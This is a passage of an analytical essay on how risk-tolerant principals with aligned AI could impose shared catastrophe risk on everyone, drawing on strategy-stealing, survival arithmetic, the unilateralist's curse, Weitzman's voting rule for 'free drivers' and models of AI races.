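# Risk-tolerant actors and the catastrophe risk everyone bears when AI power is widely shared

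## Shares of influence and a catastrophe that strikes everyone

An AI system is aligned when it reliably does what the person or organisation it works for wants. Much AI safety research aims to achieve this. A separate problem arises if that research succeeds and many owners have capable AI that serves them faithfully. If one owner likes to gamble, and the gamble could end in an irreversible global disaster, everyone else bears the risk too, however well their own AI behaves.

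A principal here is a person, company or state on whose behalf AI systems act. A principal's share is the fraction of the world's resources and influence that it controls. Aligned AI increases what a principal can do without changing its aims. For example, a drug company that gains a thousand AI chemists makes more drugs, but it is as careful or careless as it was before.

Share preservation is one fairly modest hope for a world where AI power is widely shared. The goal is for AI to leave each principal's share of influence roughly unchanged. Its appeal is that nobody has to settle whose values are right. A country with a hundredth of the world's influence before advanced AI would have about a hundredth afterwards, and could use it as it liked.

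### Copying a rival's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) gives a reason to expect shares of influence to hold steady under competition. It starts from a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. The assumption is that whatever the AI does to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans can do too, with similar results. If the AI buys land and computer chips, for example, humans can do the same on ninety-nine times the scale. Under this assumption, humans can expect to end up with about 99% of the long-run future. The same reasoning covers any two principals with different values, because it doesn't depend on the rival being a machine. In replies to readers, Christiano described the assumption as a premise one might adopt for the sake of an argument, and the post lists exceptions, including recklessness.

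The mathematics behind it comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In Taylor's set-up, each player chooses an action and then receives a share of a fixed prize. The shares are never negative and always add up to one. The game is symmetric, meaning that a player's share depends on the actions chosen, not on who the player is. Taylor proved that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition of at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average, provided it knows how the other players will play.

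To prove this, suppose k = 100, so the coalition has 99% of the players and its opponents have 1%. The coalition can split into 99 groups, each the size of the opposing side, and each group can choose its actions with the same probabilities as the opponents. All 100 groups are then the same size and play the same way, so by symmetry they have the same expected payoff. Since the payoffs add up to one, the opponents expect 1/100 and the coalition expects 99/100.

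Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees a little less than exact proportionality. The guarantee rises in steps, from a half to two thirds to three quarters, and a reader commented under Taylor's post that in some games a coalition with just under two thirds of the players can get no more than half. Taylor also noted that the best way to gain resources depends on one's current position, so copying a rival means copying how it turns circumstances into a plan, and it is not obvious how to do that.

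A shared catastrophe, an irreversible disaster that strikes all principals whoever caused it, damages the argument more than either of these. The proof first uses symmetry to show that copiers get the same payoff as the principal they copy, then uses the fixed total to turn equal payoffs into a proportional share. Once an action can destroy the prize, the total is no longer fixed, because it is one if the world survives and zero if it doesn't. The first step still works, so cautious principals who copy a gambler can expect to do as well as the gambler, but their copying also multiplies the chance that there will be nothing to divide.

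The strategy-stealing assumption can therefore hold exactly and still give no comfort. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai distinguished two claims that people tend to conflate: that a group can capture a similar amount of influence, and that capturing it leads to an acceptable outcome. When a catastrophe would strike everyone, the first claim can be true while the second is false. A cautious principal can copy a risk-tolerant actor's gamble but has good reason not to.

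### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose principal i creates a probability pᵢ of shared catastrophe each year. If the risks are independent, the probability that the world gets through the year is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ),

the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all n principals. No principal's share appears anywhere in it. Size may of course affect pᵢ, since money buys laboratories and computing power. But two principals who create the same risk count the same, even if one is a hundred times richer.

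Suppose ten principals share the world's resources. Nine of them hold 11% each, and each creates a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe. The tenth holds 1% and creates a 5% yearly risk. The chance of surviving one year is 0.999⁹ × 0.95, or about 94.1%, and the chance of surviving ten years is about 55%. The table compares this case with three variations.

| Yearly risk created | Survival, one year | Survival, ten years | Median time to catastrophe |
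|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.1%, the tenth at 5% | 94.1% | 55% | 11.5 years |
| All ten at 0.1% | 99.0% | 90% | 69 years |
| Nine at zero, the tenth at 5% | 95.0% | 60% | 13.5 years |
| All ten at 5% | 59.9% | 0.6% | 1.4 years |

Holding the tenth principal to an annual risk of 0.1% raises ten-year survival from about 55% to about 90%. If the other nine, who together own 99% of everything, gave up every risky activity, survival would rise only to 60%. In the last row, which shows strategy-stealing, all ten principals gamble alike and nobody falls behind, but the chance that any of them survives the decade is well under 1%.

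The ordinary measure of share preservation would not capture any of this, because each of the nine still has its 11% in every future that survives. If the futures that don't survive count as zero, each of the nine can expect to hold about 6% of the world's original influence after ten years, compared with almost 10% if the tenth had been held to the common level.

Work on existential risk already uses a formula of this kind. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), by the physician John Sotos, models how long a civilisation lasts once dual-use technologies let thousands or millions of people end it. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, extended the model to actors who create unequal risks. If 3,000 molecular biologists could collapse civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so, the median lifespan of civilisation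 would be 231 years. With 30,000, it would be 23. Those inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them, but the model also gives a useful conversion rule. An actor with k times the normal risk counts as k normal actors, as long as no one's yearly risk exceeds about 10%. By that rule, the tenth principal counts as fifty cautious ones, so a world of ten principals has about the same risk as one with fifty-nine cautious principals.

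Contrary to most writing on AI, Sotos concluded from the model that a superintelligence would add little danger to a world in which many humans can already end civilisation. One can doubt that conclusion and still use the arithmetic, which does not depend on who or what creates the risk.

Assuming that the risks are independent makes very little difference within a single year. Yearly survival in the main example is 94.1% if the ten risks never coincide, and 95% if the small ones only ever strike together with the large one. The assumption matters a good deal more across years. The 5% might represent doubt about whether some activity is deadly at all, and that doubt might be resolved in the first year. The tenth principal's risk would then be incurred once instead of ten times, and ten-year survival would be about 87%. Principals also react to one another, and a rival's gamble may lead a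 cautious principal to cut corners. That would raise the other pᵢ and make true survival lower than the formula gives.

If the same gamble could end only in a private loss, only the principal who took it would suffer. The tenth principal would then have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years, and if it failed, the others could carry on and perhaps buy up what was left. Competition would eliminate reckless players in this way, but a shared catastrophe would leave no competitors to carry on. Such a catastrophe also differs from ordinary pollution. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to build artificial general intelligence, contrasts the usual case, in which a third party bears the whole cost, with one in which the loss falls on all players alike. The gambler therefore has some reason for care, because it would share the loss. But it would still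 take any risk within its own tolerance, even when the others would have chosen differently.

### Why one principal accepts more risk than another

Risk tolerance is the highest probability of catastrophe a principal will accept for a given gain. If a principal values the gain from a venture at g, values what a catastrophe would destroy at L, and simply weighs outcomes by their probability, it goes ahead when (1 − q) × g is greater than q × L, where q is its own estimate of the probability of catastrophe. This means it goes ahead whenever q is below g/(g + L). A principal who values the loss at 999 times the gain will accept a probability of up to 0.1%, and one who values it at 19 times the gain will accept up to 5%. These are the two kinds of principal in the example above, and the difference between them can arise in four ways.

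A larger private gain, g, is the plainest reason an actor might accept more risk. If g were about fifty times larger, the cautious principal would act as the gambler does, with no change in its character or beliefs. A company that stands to win an entire market has a much larger g than a bystander who stands to get a slightly cheaper service.

A principal who cares little about what would be lost will assign a small value to the other term, L. This is true of a principal who counts only its own property and, less obviously, of one who leaves out future generations. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considered only people now alive and found that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient, so his result comes from a large gain as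 well as a narrowed loss and does not imply indifference. Still, someone who gives great weight to future generations could accept all of Bostrom's probabilities and refuse to take the risk.

Two principals who agree about the gain, the loss and the probability may still disagree about whether to take a gamble, because one of them gives the worst outcome extra weight. In the algebra, this amounts to multiplying L by some factor before comparing. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) notes that people differ widely in their attitudes to risk, and examines how far an AI agent should adopt its user's attitude and what guardrails society may put around it. If agents do adopt it, better-aligned ones will act more faithfully on a reckless user's preferences.

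The remaining source, a lower estimate of the danger, does not change how much risk a principal will knowingly accept. A principal who would never knowingly accept more than 0.1% may estimate a venture's risk at 0.1% when it is actually 5%. It considers itself prudent and is prudent by its own standard. When any member of a group can act alone, these errors do not cancel out, because the member who most overrates the action tends to be the one who takes it. This pattern is known as the unilateralist's curse.

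None of these principals wants the catastrophe. For someone who does, L is negative because the disaster counts as a gain, so no probability is too high. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers both deliberate destruction and harm that nobody seeks. Cheap biotechnology might let anyone with basic training kill millions, but devastation might also come from a profitable process whose side effects are hard to regulate. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great personal sacrifice the "apocalyptic residual", and a passage quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page on civilizational vulnerabilities distinguishes them from the far more numerous actors who want money, status or comfort. Similarly, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats misuse separately from accidents and indifference, and the pessimists' arguments charted in *Why They Disagree* (2025) separate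 reckless use from deliberate abuse as results of powerful tools spreading.

The survival formula doesn't include motive, so a 5% risk from a saboteur is as bad as a 5% risk from an optimist. Motive does affect what might reduce the risk. Better evidence could sway a principal who underestimates the danger, but not one who understands it and thinks the gamble is worthwhile. A safety measure with few drawbacks would appeal to any of the four, since none of them gains from the disaster, but the saboteur would switch it off.

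### Limits on harm and limits on risk

Societies restrain dangerous conduct mainly through harm limits, which forbid or penalise damage to others, and risk limits, which cap the probability of damage an actor may create, whether or not damage follows. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has broken a risk limit but not a harm limit.

Keeping everyone's share intact may require common limits on the risks each principal takes, because limits on harm do little to prevent catastrophe. Harm limits appeal to people who want to preserve shares because they leave principals free to use what they own as they please until they injure someone. But the tenth principal causes no catastrophe in nineteen years out of twenty, so a rule triggered by catastrophe would not restrain it in those years, and in the twentieth no court would be left to enforce the rule. The threat of a penalty also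 adds little deterrence, since the principal would already lose everything in the disaster. Harm limits may work better where the same carelessness also causes smaller accidents, for which victims can sue and regulators can impose fines.

A risk limit constrains the tenth principal every year, but it requires somebody to estimate a probability that no one has observed, get others to agree on a ceiling, and inspect each principal's affairs to check compliance. AI companies have made little progress on this by themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the companies' published safety policies, found that no provider expressed its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability, and almost all scored below 10% on defining a tolerance at all. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports that other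 dangerous industries combine mandatory standards and enforcement with liability for damage, and describes comparable mechanisms for AI as nascent or absent.

A risk ceiling that looks strict for one actor can also allow a high total risk for the world. If ten principals each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of surviving ten years is about 90%. If the same resources are divided among a hundred principals under the same ceiling, it drops to about 37%. To keep the total risk constant, the ceiling would have to be 0.01%, which would give every principal, including the nine who were careful all along, less room to act than before.

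## Models in which the most willing actor decides for everyone

When any one actor can start something that affects everyone, the most willing actor in effect decides for everyone, even if the others hold back for good reasons. Two models of this situation differ on why one actor is more willing than the rest. In the first, all the actors want the same thing, but one of them makes a mistake. In the second, they all know the facts, but one wants more of the risky activity than the others do.

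### Honest mistakes

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty nations that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it. One estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the world's average temperature falls by almost 1°. Each nation tries to judge what would be best for everyone, and the one with the most favourable estimate acts on it. The same thing happens at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the prize is worth.

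Suppose N actors are considering an initiative whose true value to the world is V*. Nobody can observe V*. Each actor instead sees V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and goes ahead if the result is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. If V* is negative, an actor holds back only when its error is no larger than −V*, which happens with probability F(−V*). All N actors hold back with probability F(−V*)ᴺ, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

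P = 1 − F(−V*)ᴺ.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, so the initiative is bad for the world by about the size of an ordinary misjudgement. A single actor would go ahead with a probability of 16%. Even if each actor's judgement stays equally good, the probability that at least one goes ahead rises to 29% with two actors, 50% with four, 58% with five and 97% with twenty.

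An actor has to make a bigger mistake to judge a terrible idea good, but the more actors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will. If an initiative's true value is −3, a single actor would go ahead in about one case in 740, at least one of five actors in about one in 150, and at least one of a hundred in about one in eight. An earlier draft by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), *The Unilateralist's Curse*, includes a proof that this probability approaches certainty as the number of actors grows. The exception is when errors have an upper limit and even the largest possible error could not make the initiative look worthwhile. Wide access to a dangerous capability is therefore a worry even if nearly everyone who has it is sensible.

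When anyone can act alone, the outcome depends only on the highest estimate in the group, which gets less accurate as the group grows. Out of five unbiased estimates, the highest is too high by 1.16 standard deviations on average, and out of a hundred by about 2.5. The group's collective judgement, by contrast, improves with size if its members are each right more often than not and err independently, according to Condorcet's jury theorem.

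The formula also depends on the errors being independent. If all the actors made the same error, the chance of a bad initiative going ahead would stay at 16% however many of them there were. Taking a vote would no longer help, because everyone would vote the same way. Principals who all took advice from the same AI model might make nearly the same errors.

A veto reverses the problem. If any one of five actors can block an initiative, one with a true value of +1 will go ahead only 42% of the time, because somebody usually underrates it enough to block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can block most resolutions, although they note that some vetoes reflect national interest rather than a different view of the common good.

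Economists had worked out much of this three decades earlier. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared a "polyarchy", where any one reviewer can approve a project, with a hierarchy, where every reviewer must approve it. If there are two reviewers and each approves 90% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, the polyarchy accepts 99% of the good projects and 19% of the bad ones, while the hierarchy accepts 81% of the good and 1% of the bad. If 99 projects in 100 are good, then at these error rates the hierarchy is better once the loss from a bad project is more than 99 times the gain from a good one. The loss from a shared catastrophe could easily be that large, but if only one project in a million were deadly, the loss would have to be about a million times the gain for the hierarchy to be better.

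Sah and Stiglitz loosely compared a market economy to a polyarchy made up of hierarchies, in which each firm has its own internal checks but any firm can act. With the same error rates, five firms with one reviewer each have a 41% chance of letting a given bad project through. If each firm adds a second reviewer, the chance drops to about 5%. With a hundred such firms, it rises to 63%. Internal review can therefore offset growth in the number of actors, but only up to a point.

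A company's approval procedure may also affect how willing it is to take risks. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) shows that the same people can form organisations with markedly different attitudes to risk, depending on whether one person's approval is enough or everyone must agree.

### Ways of correcting the mistake

Bostrom and colleagues propose countering the unilateralist's curse with a "principle of conformity". Under this principle, people acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the extra initiatives the curse would otherwise produce. The same applies to blocking an initiative alone. One obvious difficulty is that lone dissenters have sometimes done a great deal of good. However, people can follow the principle by discussing the decision, adjusting their own estimates, or deferring to the group, so they need not change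 their minds.

Discussion is the most effective remedy when it is possible. If five actors pool their estimates and act on the average, most of their errors cancel out, and the chance of going ahead with the bad initiative falls from 58% to 1.3%. But the actors may not know who the others are, and sharing the information may itself be dangerous. Scientists can't consult widely about whether to publish a recipe for a deadly virus without giving away the recipe. People also keep disagreeing after hearing the same evidence. The economist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions, and know each other's conclusions, cannot disagree, but people seldom start from the same assumptions.

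An actor who can't talk to the others can still correct its own estimate. Experienced bidders offer less than they think a prize is worth because winning would suggest they had overestimated it. Similarly, an actor can ask what an initiative is likely to be worth if nobody else is willing to go ahead with it. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious actors should be when the true values of initiatives follow the same bell curve as the errors. A single actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

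For four actors facing an initiative with a true value of −1, the higher threshold cuts the chance that somebody goes ahead from 50% to about 9%. It also makes them more likely to miss a good initiative. One with a true value of +1 would go ahead 94% of the time, compared with 99.9% if each actor trusted its own estimate. To get the threshold right, each actor has to know roughly how many others there are and how large their errors tend to be, and has to trust them to use the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could usually do this.

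Deference requires less reasoning from actors, who can keep their own opinions about an initiative as long as they let the group decide. The paper calls this "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest person may decide, the group is no more likely to make a mistake than one person acting alone. The table compares several rules for five actors with standard normal errors.

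| Rule | Chance a bad initiative (−1) goes ahead | Chance a good initiative (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| Act on the average estimate | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote does almost as well as pooling every estimate, and voters only have to say yes or no. If a vote is impossible, each actor can try to predict how one would turn out and act on the prediction. Actors can also defer to existing laws, but national laws are not enough for an initiative with global effects, because the country that views it most favourably is most likely to permit it.

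Deciding who should vote is harder. A vote limited to actors capable of carrying out the initiative leaves out those who decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never developed the means. In AI, a vote among the companies able to build the most dangerous systems would have this flaw, and it would also leave out the millions of people who might be affected. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether a nation that intends to go ahead whatever the result should get a vote, since it would influence the others' decisions without giving up any freedom of its own.

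Well-meaning actors might avoid some of these mistakes without any formal rule. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, studied jurors who think about when their own vote would change the verdict, and found that requiring unanimity could then lead to many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals. A forum post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, applies their reasoning to scientists deciding whether to publish a risky paper. A scientist's choice matters only if nobody else publishes. If the others are following their own impressions, their silence means they all think the paper is harmful, so the scientist should stay silent too. But if everyone reasoned like this, silence would no longer reveal what anyone thought, and the scientist might as well publish. The solution is for each scientist with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time.

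In the post's example, fifteen scientists each have a 75% chance of judging a paper correctly, and the paper is equally likely to be good or bad. Each scientist who thinks it is good should publish it with a probability of about 15%. A harmful paper then comes out about 43% of the time, compared with almost 99% if they all follow their own impressions and less than 2% if they take a majority vote. Adding more scientists barely changes the 43%. So rational actors are not bound to make the mistake, but they still do much better by voting. These results assume that the scientists have the same goals.

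### Different wishes about the same risk

The twenty nations might instead agree about what the sulphate particles would do but want different temperatures. A hot country with failing harvests might want a lot of cooling, and a cold one none. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, modelled this kind of disagreement. He called geoengineering a "gob", something that can be good or bad depending on who receives it and how much there is. Every country has to live with the same amount. Weitzman cites an estimate that offsetting the warming projected for this century would cost about eight billion dollars a year, which a country with a medium-sized economy could afford.

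The nation that wants the most solar geoengineering becomes the "free driver", which can afford to provide it alone and provides too much. A free rider, by contrast, leaves others to pay for something everyone wants, so there is too little of it. *International Climate Agreements under The Threat of Solar Geoengineering* (McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues, 2023) credits the term "free driver" to earlier work by Wagner and Weitzman and cites experimental evidence that people do behave as free drivers.

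Suppose nation i prefers level xᵢ. Any nation can raise the level at no cost, and nobody can lower it. Any nation that wants a higher level will raise it, so the level rises to the highest preferred one, max(xᵢ). This satisfies the free driver, and every nation that wanted less has to accept it. If others could easily undo what the free driver did, there would be no settled outcome, but Weitzman judged that geoengineering would be hard to counteract. Catastrophe risk seems similar, since one principal's caution doesn't cancel the risk that another creates.

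To say which level would be best, Weitzman assumed that people mind having too much more than they mind having too little. If the actual level is y and a person wants x, the person's loss is

λ(y − x) when y is at or above x, and (1 − λ)(x − y) when y is below x.

The weight λ is the same for everyone and lies between a half and one. Weitzman suggested 3/4, which makes each unit of excess three times as bad as a unit of shortfall, though he called the choice somewhat arbitrary. The best level for society minimizes the total loss.

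Voters can find that level without anyone having to calculate it. If the level rises slightly, the fraction G of voters who already have as much as they want each lose λ per unit, and the others each gain 1 − λ. The average loss per voter therefore changes by λG − (1 − λ)(1 − G) = G − (1 − λ) per unit. Raising the level reduces the average loss when G is below 1 − λ, meaning that more than a fraction λ of voters want more. So raising the level should require a fraction λ of the votes, and lowering it only 1 − λ. Weitzman proved that a level is best for society exactly when no other level can beat it under this rule. With λ = 3/4, raising the level takes three quarters of the votes and lowering it takes one quarter.

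The same method can set a level of catastrophe risk. Suppose five voters with equal votes prefer yearly risks of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%. The table gives the total loss at each level, with λ = 3/4 and each percentage point counting as one unit.

| Yearly risk | Voters who want more | Voters who want less | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0 | 1.70 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 0.2% | 3 | 1 | 1.55 |
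| 0.5% | 2 | 2 | 1.78 |
| 1% | 1 | 3 | 2.65 |
| 5% | 0 | 4 | 13.65 |

With no rule, the level is 5%, although four of the five voters want less. Under the three-quarters rule, four votes can raise the level and two can lower it, so it settles at 0.2%. Under a simple majority, it would settle at 0.5%. Losses differ little at low levels, so the choice of rule matters much less than having one. Even a complete ban would be far better for the group than letting the most tolerant voter decide.

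Voters also gain nothing by exaggerating. If the most tolerant voter claimed to want a 50% risk, the vote would still set the risk at 0.2%, because only the number of people on each side matters. If the group averaged everyone's wishes instead, the same exaggeration would raise the risk from 1.4% to 10.4%.

A vote of this kind fits well with share preservation. Take the earlier example of nine principals who each hold 11% of the world's resources and want a 0.1% risk, and a tenth who holds 1% and wants 5%. If votes are in proportion to shares, the outcome is 0.1% under a simple majority or any stricter rule. The tenth principal has 1% of the say over the risk. Without a vote, it has all of it. (Weitzman himself suggested giving countries votes in proportion to their population.)

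The weakest assumption, as Weitzman acknowledged, is that everyone suffers equally from each unit of excess or shortfall. Principals often gamble because they stand to gain more than others. Suppose each unit harms the most tolerant of the five voters more than twelve times as much as it harms anyone else. With λ = 3/4, the level that minimises total loss would then be 5%, and a vote with equal weights would not select it. Some people would take this as an argument against adding up losses, since doing so allows one person's large profit to outweigh four people's safety.

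Weitzman also admitted he had no good answer to why countries would join. There are few precedents for international votes that bind the losers, and his proposed assembly would need an executive body that could penalise countries that disobey. The free driver has an especially good reason to stay out. In the five-voter example, moving from 5% to 0.2% leaves the most tolerant voter 1.2 units worse off, while the other four gain 13.3 in total.

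### Why sharing information isn't enough

In the unilateralist's curse, the actor who goes ahead is making a mistake by its own standards. It would be glad to hear the others' evidence, and might even welcome a rule that stopped it. It can also learn from their reluctance, which suggests that the initiative is worse than it looks. A free driver already knows what the initiative will do, so it can learn from the others' reluctance only that they want something different, which it may have known all along.

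Sharing information can even make things worse. Suppose that, in the earlier example of five actors and an initiative worth −1 to the world, the fifth actor also gets a private benefit worth 2. By its own standards the initiative is worth +1, so it will go ahead whenever it estimates the value to the world at above −2. If the five keep their estimates to themselves, the fifth goes ahead 84% of the time, and at least one of the five does so 92% of the time. If they pool their estimates, the other four almost always hold back, but the fifth goes ahead about 99% of the time, because pooling corrects the overestimates of harm that sometimes held it back.

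The two cases can look the same from the outside, since in both one actor goes ahead while the rest hold back. Many real cases will be a mixture, because the actor who goes ahead is likely to be both more tolerant of risk and more optimistic than average. In a footnote to their draft, Bostrom and colleagues make a similar distinction for self-interested actors, who may harm the common good either because their interests conflict with it or because they overestimate what they will gain.

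Reducing what the free driver stands to gain may work better than giving it more information. In the model by McEvoy and colleagues, countries want less geoengineering when the world does more to cut greenhouse gas emissions. This gives other countries an incentive, termed "anti-driver" in the paper, to restrain the free driver by cutting their own emissions further. If the incentive is strong enough, the threat of geoengineering leads more countries to join a climate agreement and make deeper cuts. For catastrophe risk, the equivalent might be to give a risk-tolerant company a stake in safer work, so that it has less to gain from the gamble. This could be expensive, and it might reward companies for appearing reckless.

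### When separate risks add up

In Weitzman's model, everyone lives with the highest level that anyone wants. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the total amount of a public good may be the sum of individual contributions, or it may depend only on the smallest or only on the largest. Catastrophe risk is closest to a sum. By the survival formula, the combined risk from independent sources is slightly less than the sum of their risks, because more than one catastrophe might strike in the same year.

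If each of the five voters ran its own venture at its preferred level of risk, the total yearly risk would be 6.7%. Weitzman's model counts only the largest risk, which is 5%, so it is not far off in this case. It is much further off when several moderately careful actors create similar risks. Five actors who each create a 1% risk produce a total of 4.9%, and a hundred who each create 0.1% produce 9.5%, but the model would put these totals at 1% and 0.1%.

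The most risk-tolerant actor sets the total risk when all the actors care about the overall pace of AI development and the benefits and risks of a faster pace fall on everyone. Actors who think the total risk is already too high then add nothing to it, and the most tolerant one raises it to the level it prefers. But if each actor wants the profits from its own venture, all the ventures go ahead and the risks accumulate. Competing AI companies look more like the second case.

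The unilateralist's curse has a similar limit. It fits best when one act decides the outcome for everyone, as when somebody publishes a dangerous method and a second publication would add little. If five actors are instead deciding whether to build separate dangerous systems, the number who go ahead matters because each would add its own risk. With a true value of −1 and standard normal errors, two or more of the five would go ahead about 18% of the time.

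Caution is more worthwhile when risks accumulate across actors than it would be if only the largest risk counted. If only the largest counted, a careful actor's safeguards would achieve nothing as long as somebody else was running a larger risk. In *You Can Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2002) describe two small neighbouring countries, each with a nuclear reactor that has a 10% chance of melting down unless the country pays for safeguards. A meltdown in either country would cost each country 1,000, and a second meltdown would make things no worse. If neither country pays for safeguards, each can expect to lose 190. Safeguards reduce a country's expected loss by 100 if its neighbour has them, and by 90 if its neighbour does not.

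So safeguards keep most of their value even when a neighbour is careless. But if they cost 95, each country will pay for them only if the other does, and both may end up without them. The effect can be much stronger with more sources of danger. In a computer network where an intruder can reach every machine through any unprotected one, the benefit of protecting a single machine approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. Heal and Kunreuther also found that one influential firm, or a small group of them, can sometimes lead all the others to take precautions.

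Accumulation also weakens one of Weitzman's reasons for optimism. He thought free driving might be slightly easier to govern than greenhouse gas emissions, because countries would only have to agree on a level and not on who should pay for it. That holds for a sunshade, which one country can put up for everyone. But if five principals vote for a total yearly risk of 0.2%, they still have to decide how much each may create. Equal shares would be about 0.04% each, and each principal would have an argument for more. They would need a risk budget, a total probability of catastrophe that they accept for a period and divide among themselves.

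### The checks that already exist

Both models leave out most of the institutions that can stop a willing actor from deciding for everyone else. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, wrote that the argument "has the advantage of being true", but thought society often has the problem under control. A single city could probably afford to start geoengineering the planet, yet it is hard to imagine one doing so over the objections of the rest of the world. Countries usually handle such matters through long, tedious negotiations, in which they share information and compare estimates.

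Armstrong also gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. Many others are looking for similar molecules, so the curse implies that the researcher should be cautious about putting the drug forward, but stopping so early would make little sense because drug development includes many later stages designed to find dangers. Likewise, society benefits from letting entrepreneurs try, even though most overestimate their chances. An overoptimistic actor does little damage when somebody else will catch the mistake. In the five-actor example, an independent check that stopped nine out of ten bad initiatives would cut the chance of one going ahead from 58% to about 8%.

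Armstrong says the curse matters most where such checks are missing, which he thinks is likely with small risks of extreme harm, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies. Extreme disasters are rare, so people have little data and have to rely on theoretical models, whose estimates can differ widely, and this makes the curse worse. If the typical error in the five-actor example were twice as large, the chance of somebody going ahead would rise from 58% to 84%. Armstrong thought research to make flu viruses more dangerous showed the problem. The scientists defended it with the usual internal reviews and appeals to the value of knowledge, which had been adequate for ordinary research but not for a small chance of a pandemic.

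Armstrong thought future AI would combine all three, although he did not think the AI of 2016 did. The expert survey published in 2026 described mandatory safety enforcement for AI as nascent or absent, which suggests that at least the lack of regulation has persisted.

His reply moves the argument from whether the curse is real to whether anyone can catch a mistake in time. A drug goes through the later stages of testing before the public is exposed. Testing a powerful AI system might itself be the dangerous step, and nobody could correct the error after a shared catastrophe. His examples also deal mainly with mistakes. Negotiation can restrain a free driver too, but Armstrong describes it as ending when all the powerful actors have at least grudgingly accepted the result and the few weaker objectors have been overruled. A risk-tolerant principal with a small share could be overruled if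 the others noticed what it was doing, but one with a large share would have to agree.

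## Models of races in which disaster would fall on every rival

In the unilateralist's curse and in Weitzman's model, the most willing actor decides for everyone, but the others stay as cautious as before. In a race, the others may become less cautious too. A company that wants another year of testing may skip it if a competitor is about to release a similar system, since waiting would lose it the market and still leave it exposed to any disaster the competitor causes.

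### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's s is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the resulting disaster is equally bad for every team.

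Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A laboratory may know what resources it has but not how hard the problem is. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But with n teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that value is more than 1, teams choose full safety.

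With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams would take full precautions, while five would each choose a safety level of 0.4, leaving a 60% chance of disaster. The five would gain nothing from the added risk, because each would have a one-in-five chance of winning, the same as if they had all taken full precautions.

The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2 under different assumptions about what the teams know.

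| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the risk in this model, as one would expect. Less obviously, more information can increase it too. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leading team only has to be fast enough that the second team gives up trying to overtake it. It settles on a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity, so the risk is higher when the race is close. The average lead with five teams is half what it is with two. Sharing information corrects mistakes in the unilateralist's curse, but here it lets teams see how close their rivals are. Secrecy, however, makes it harder to build the trust that would reduce enmity.

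Adding teams usually raises the risk, but extra teams can lower it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners under these conditions, and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

### A cost that appears on both sides

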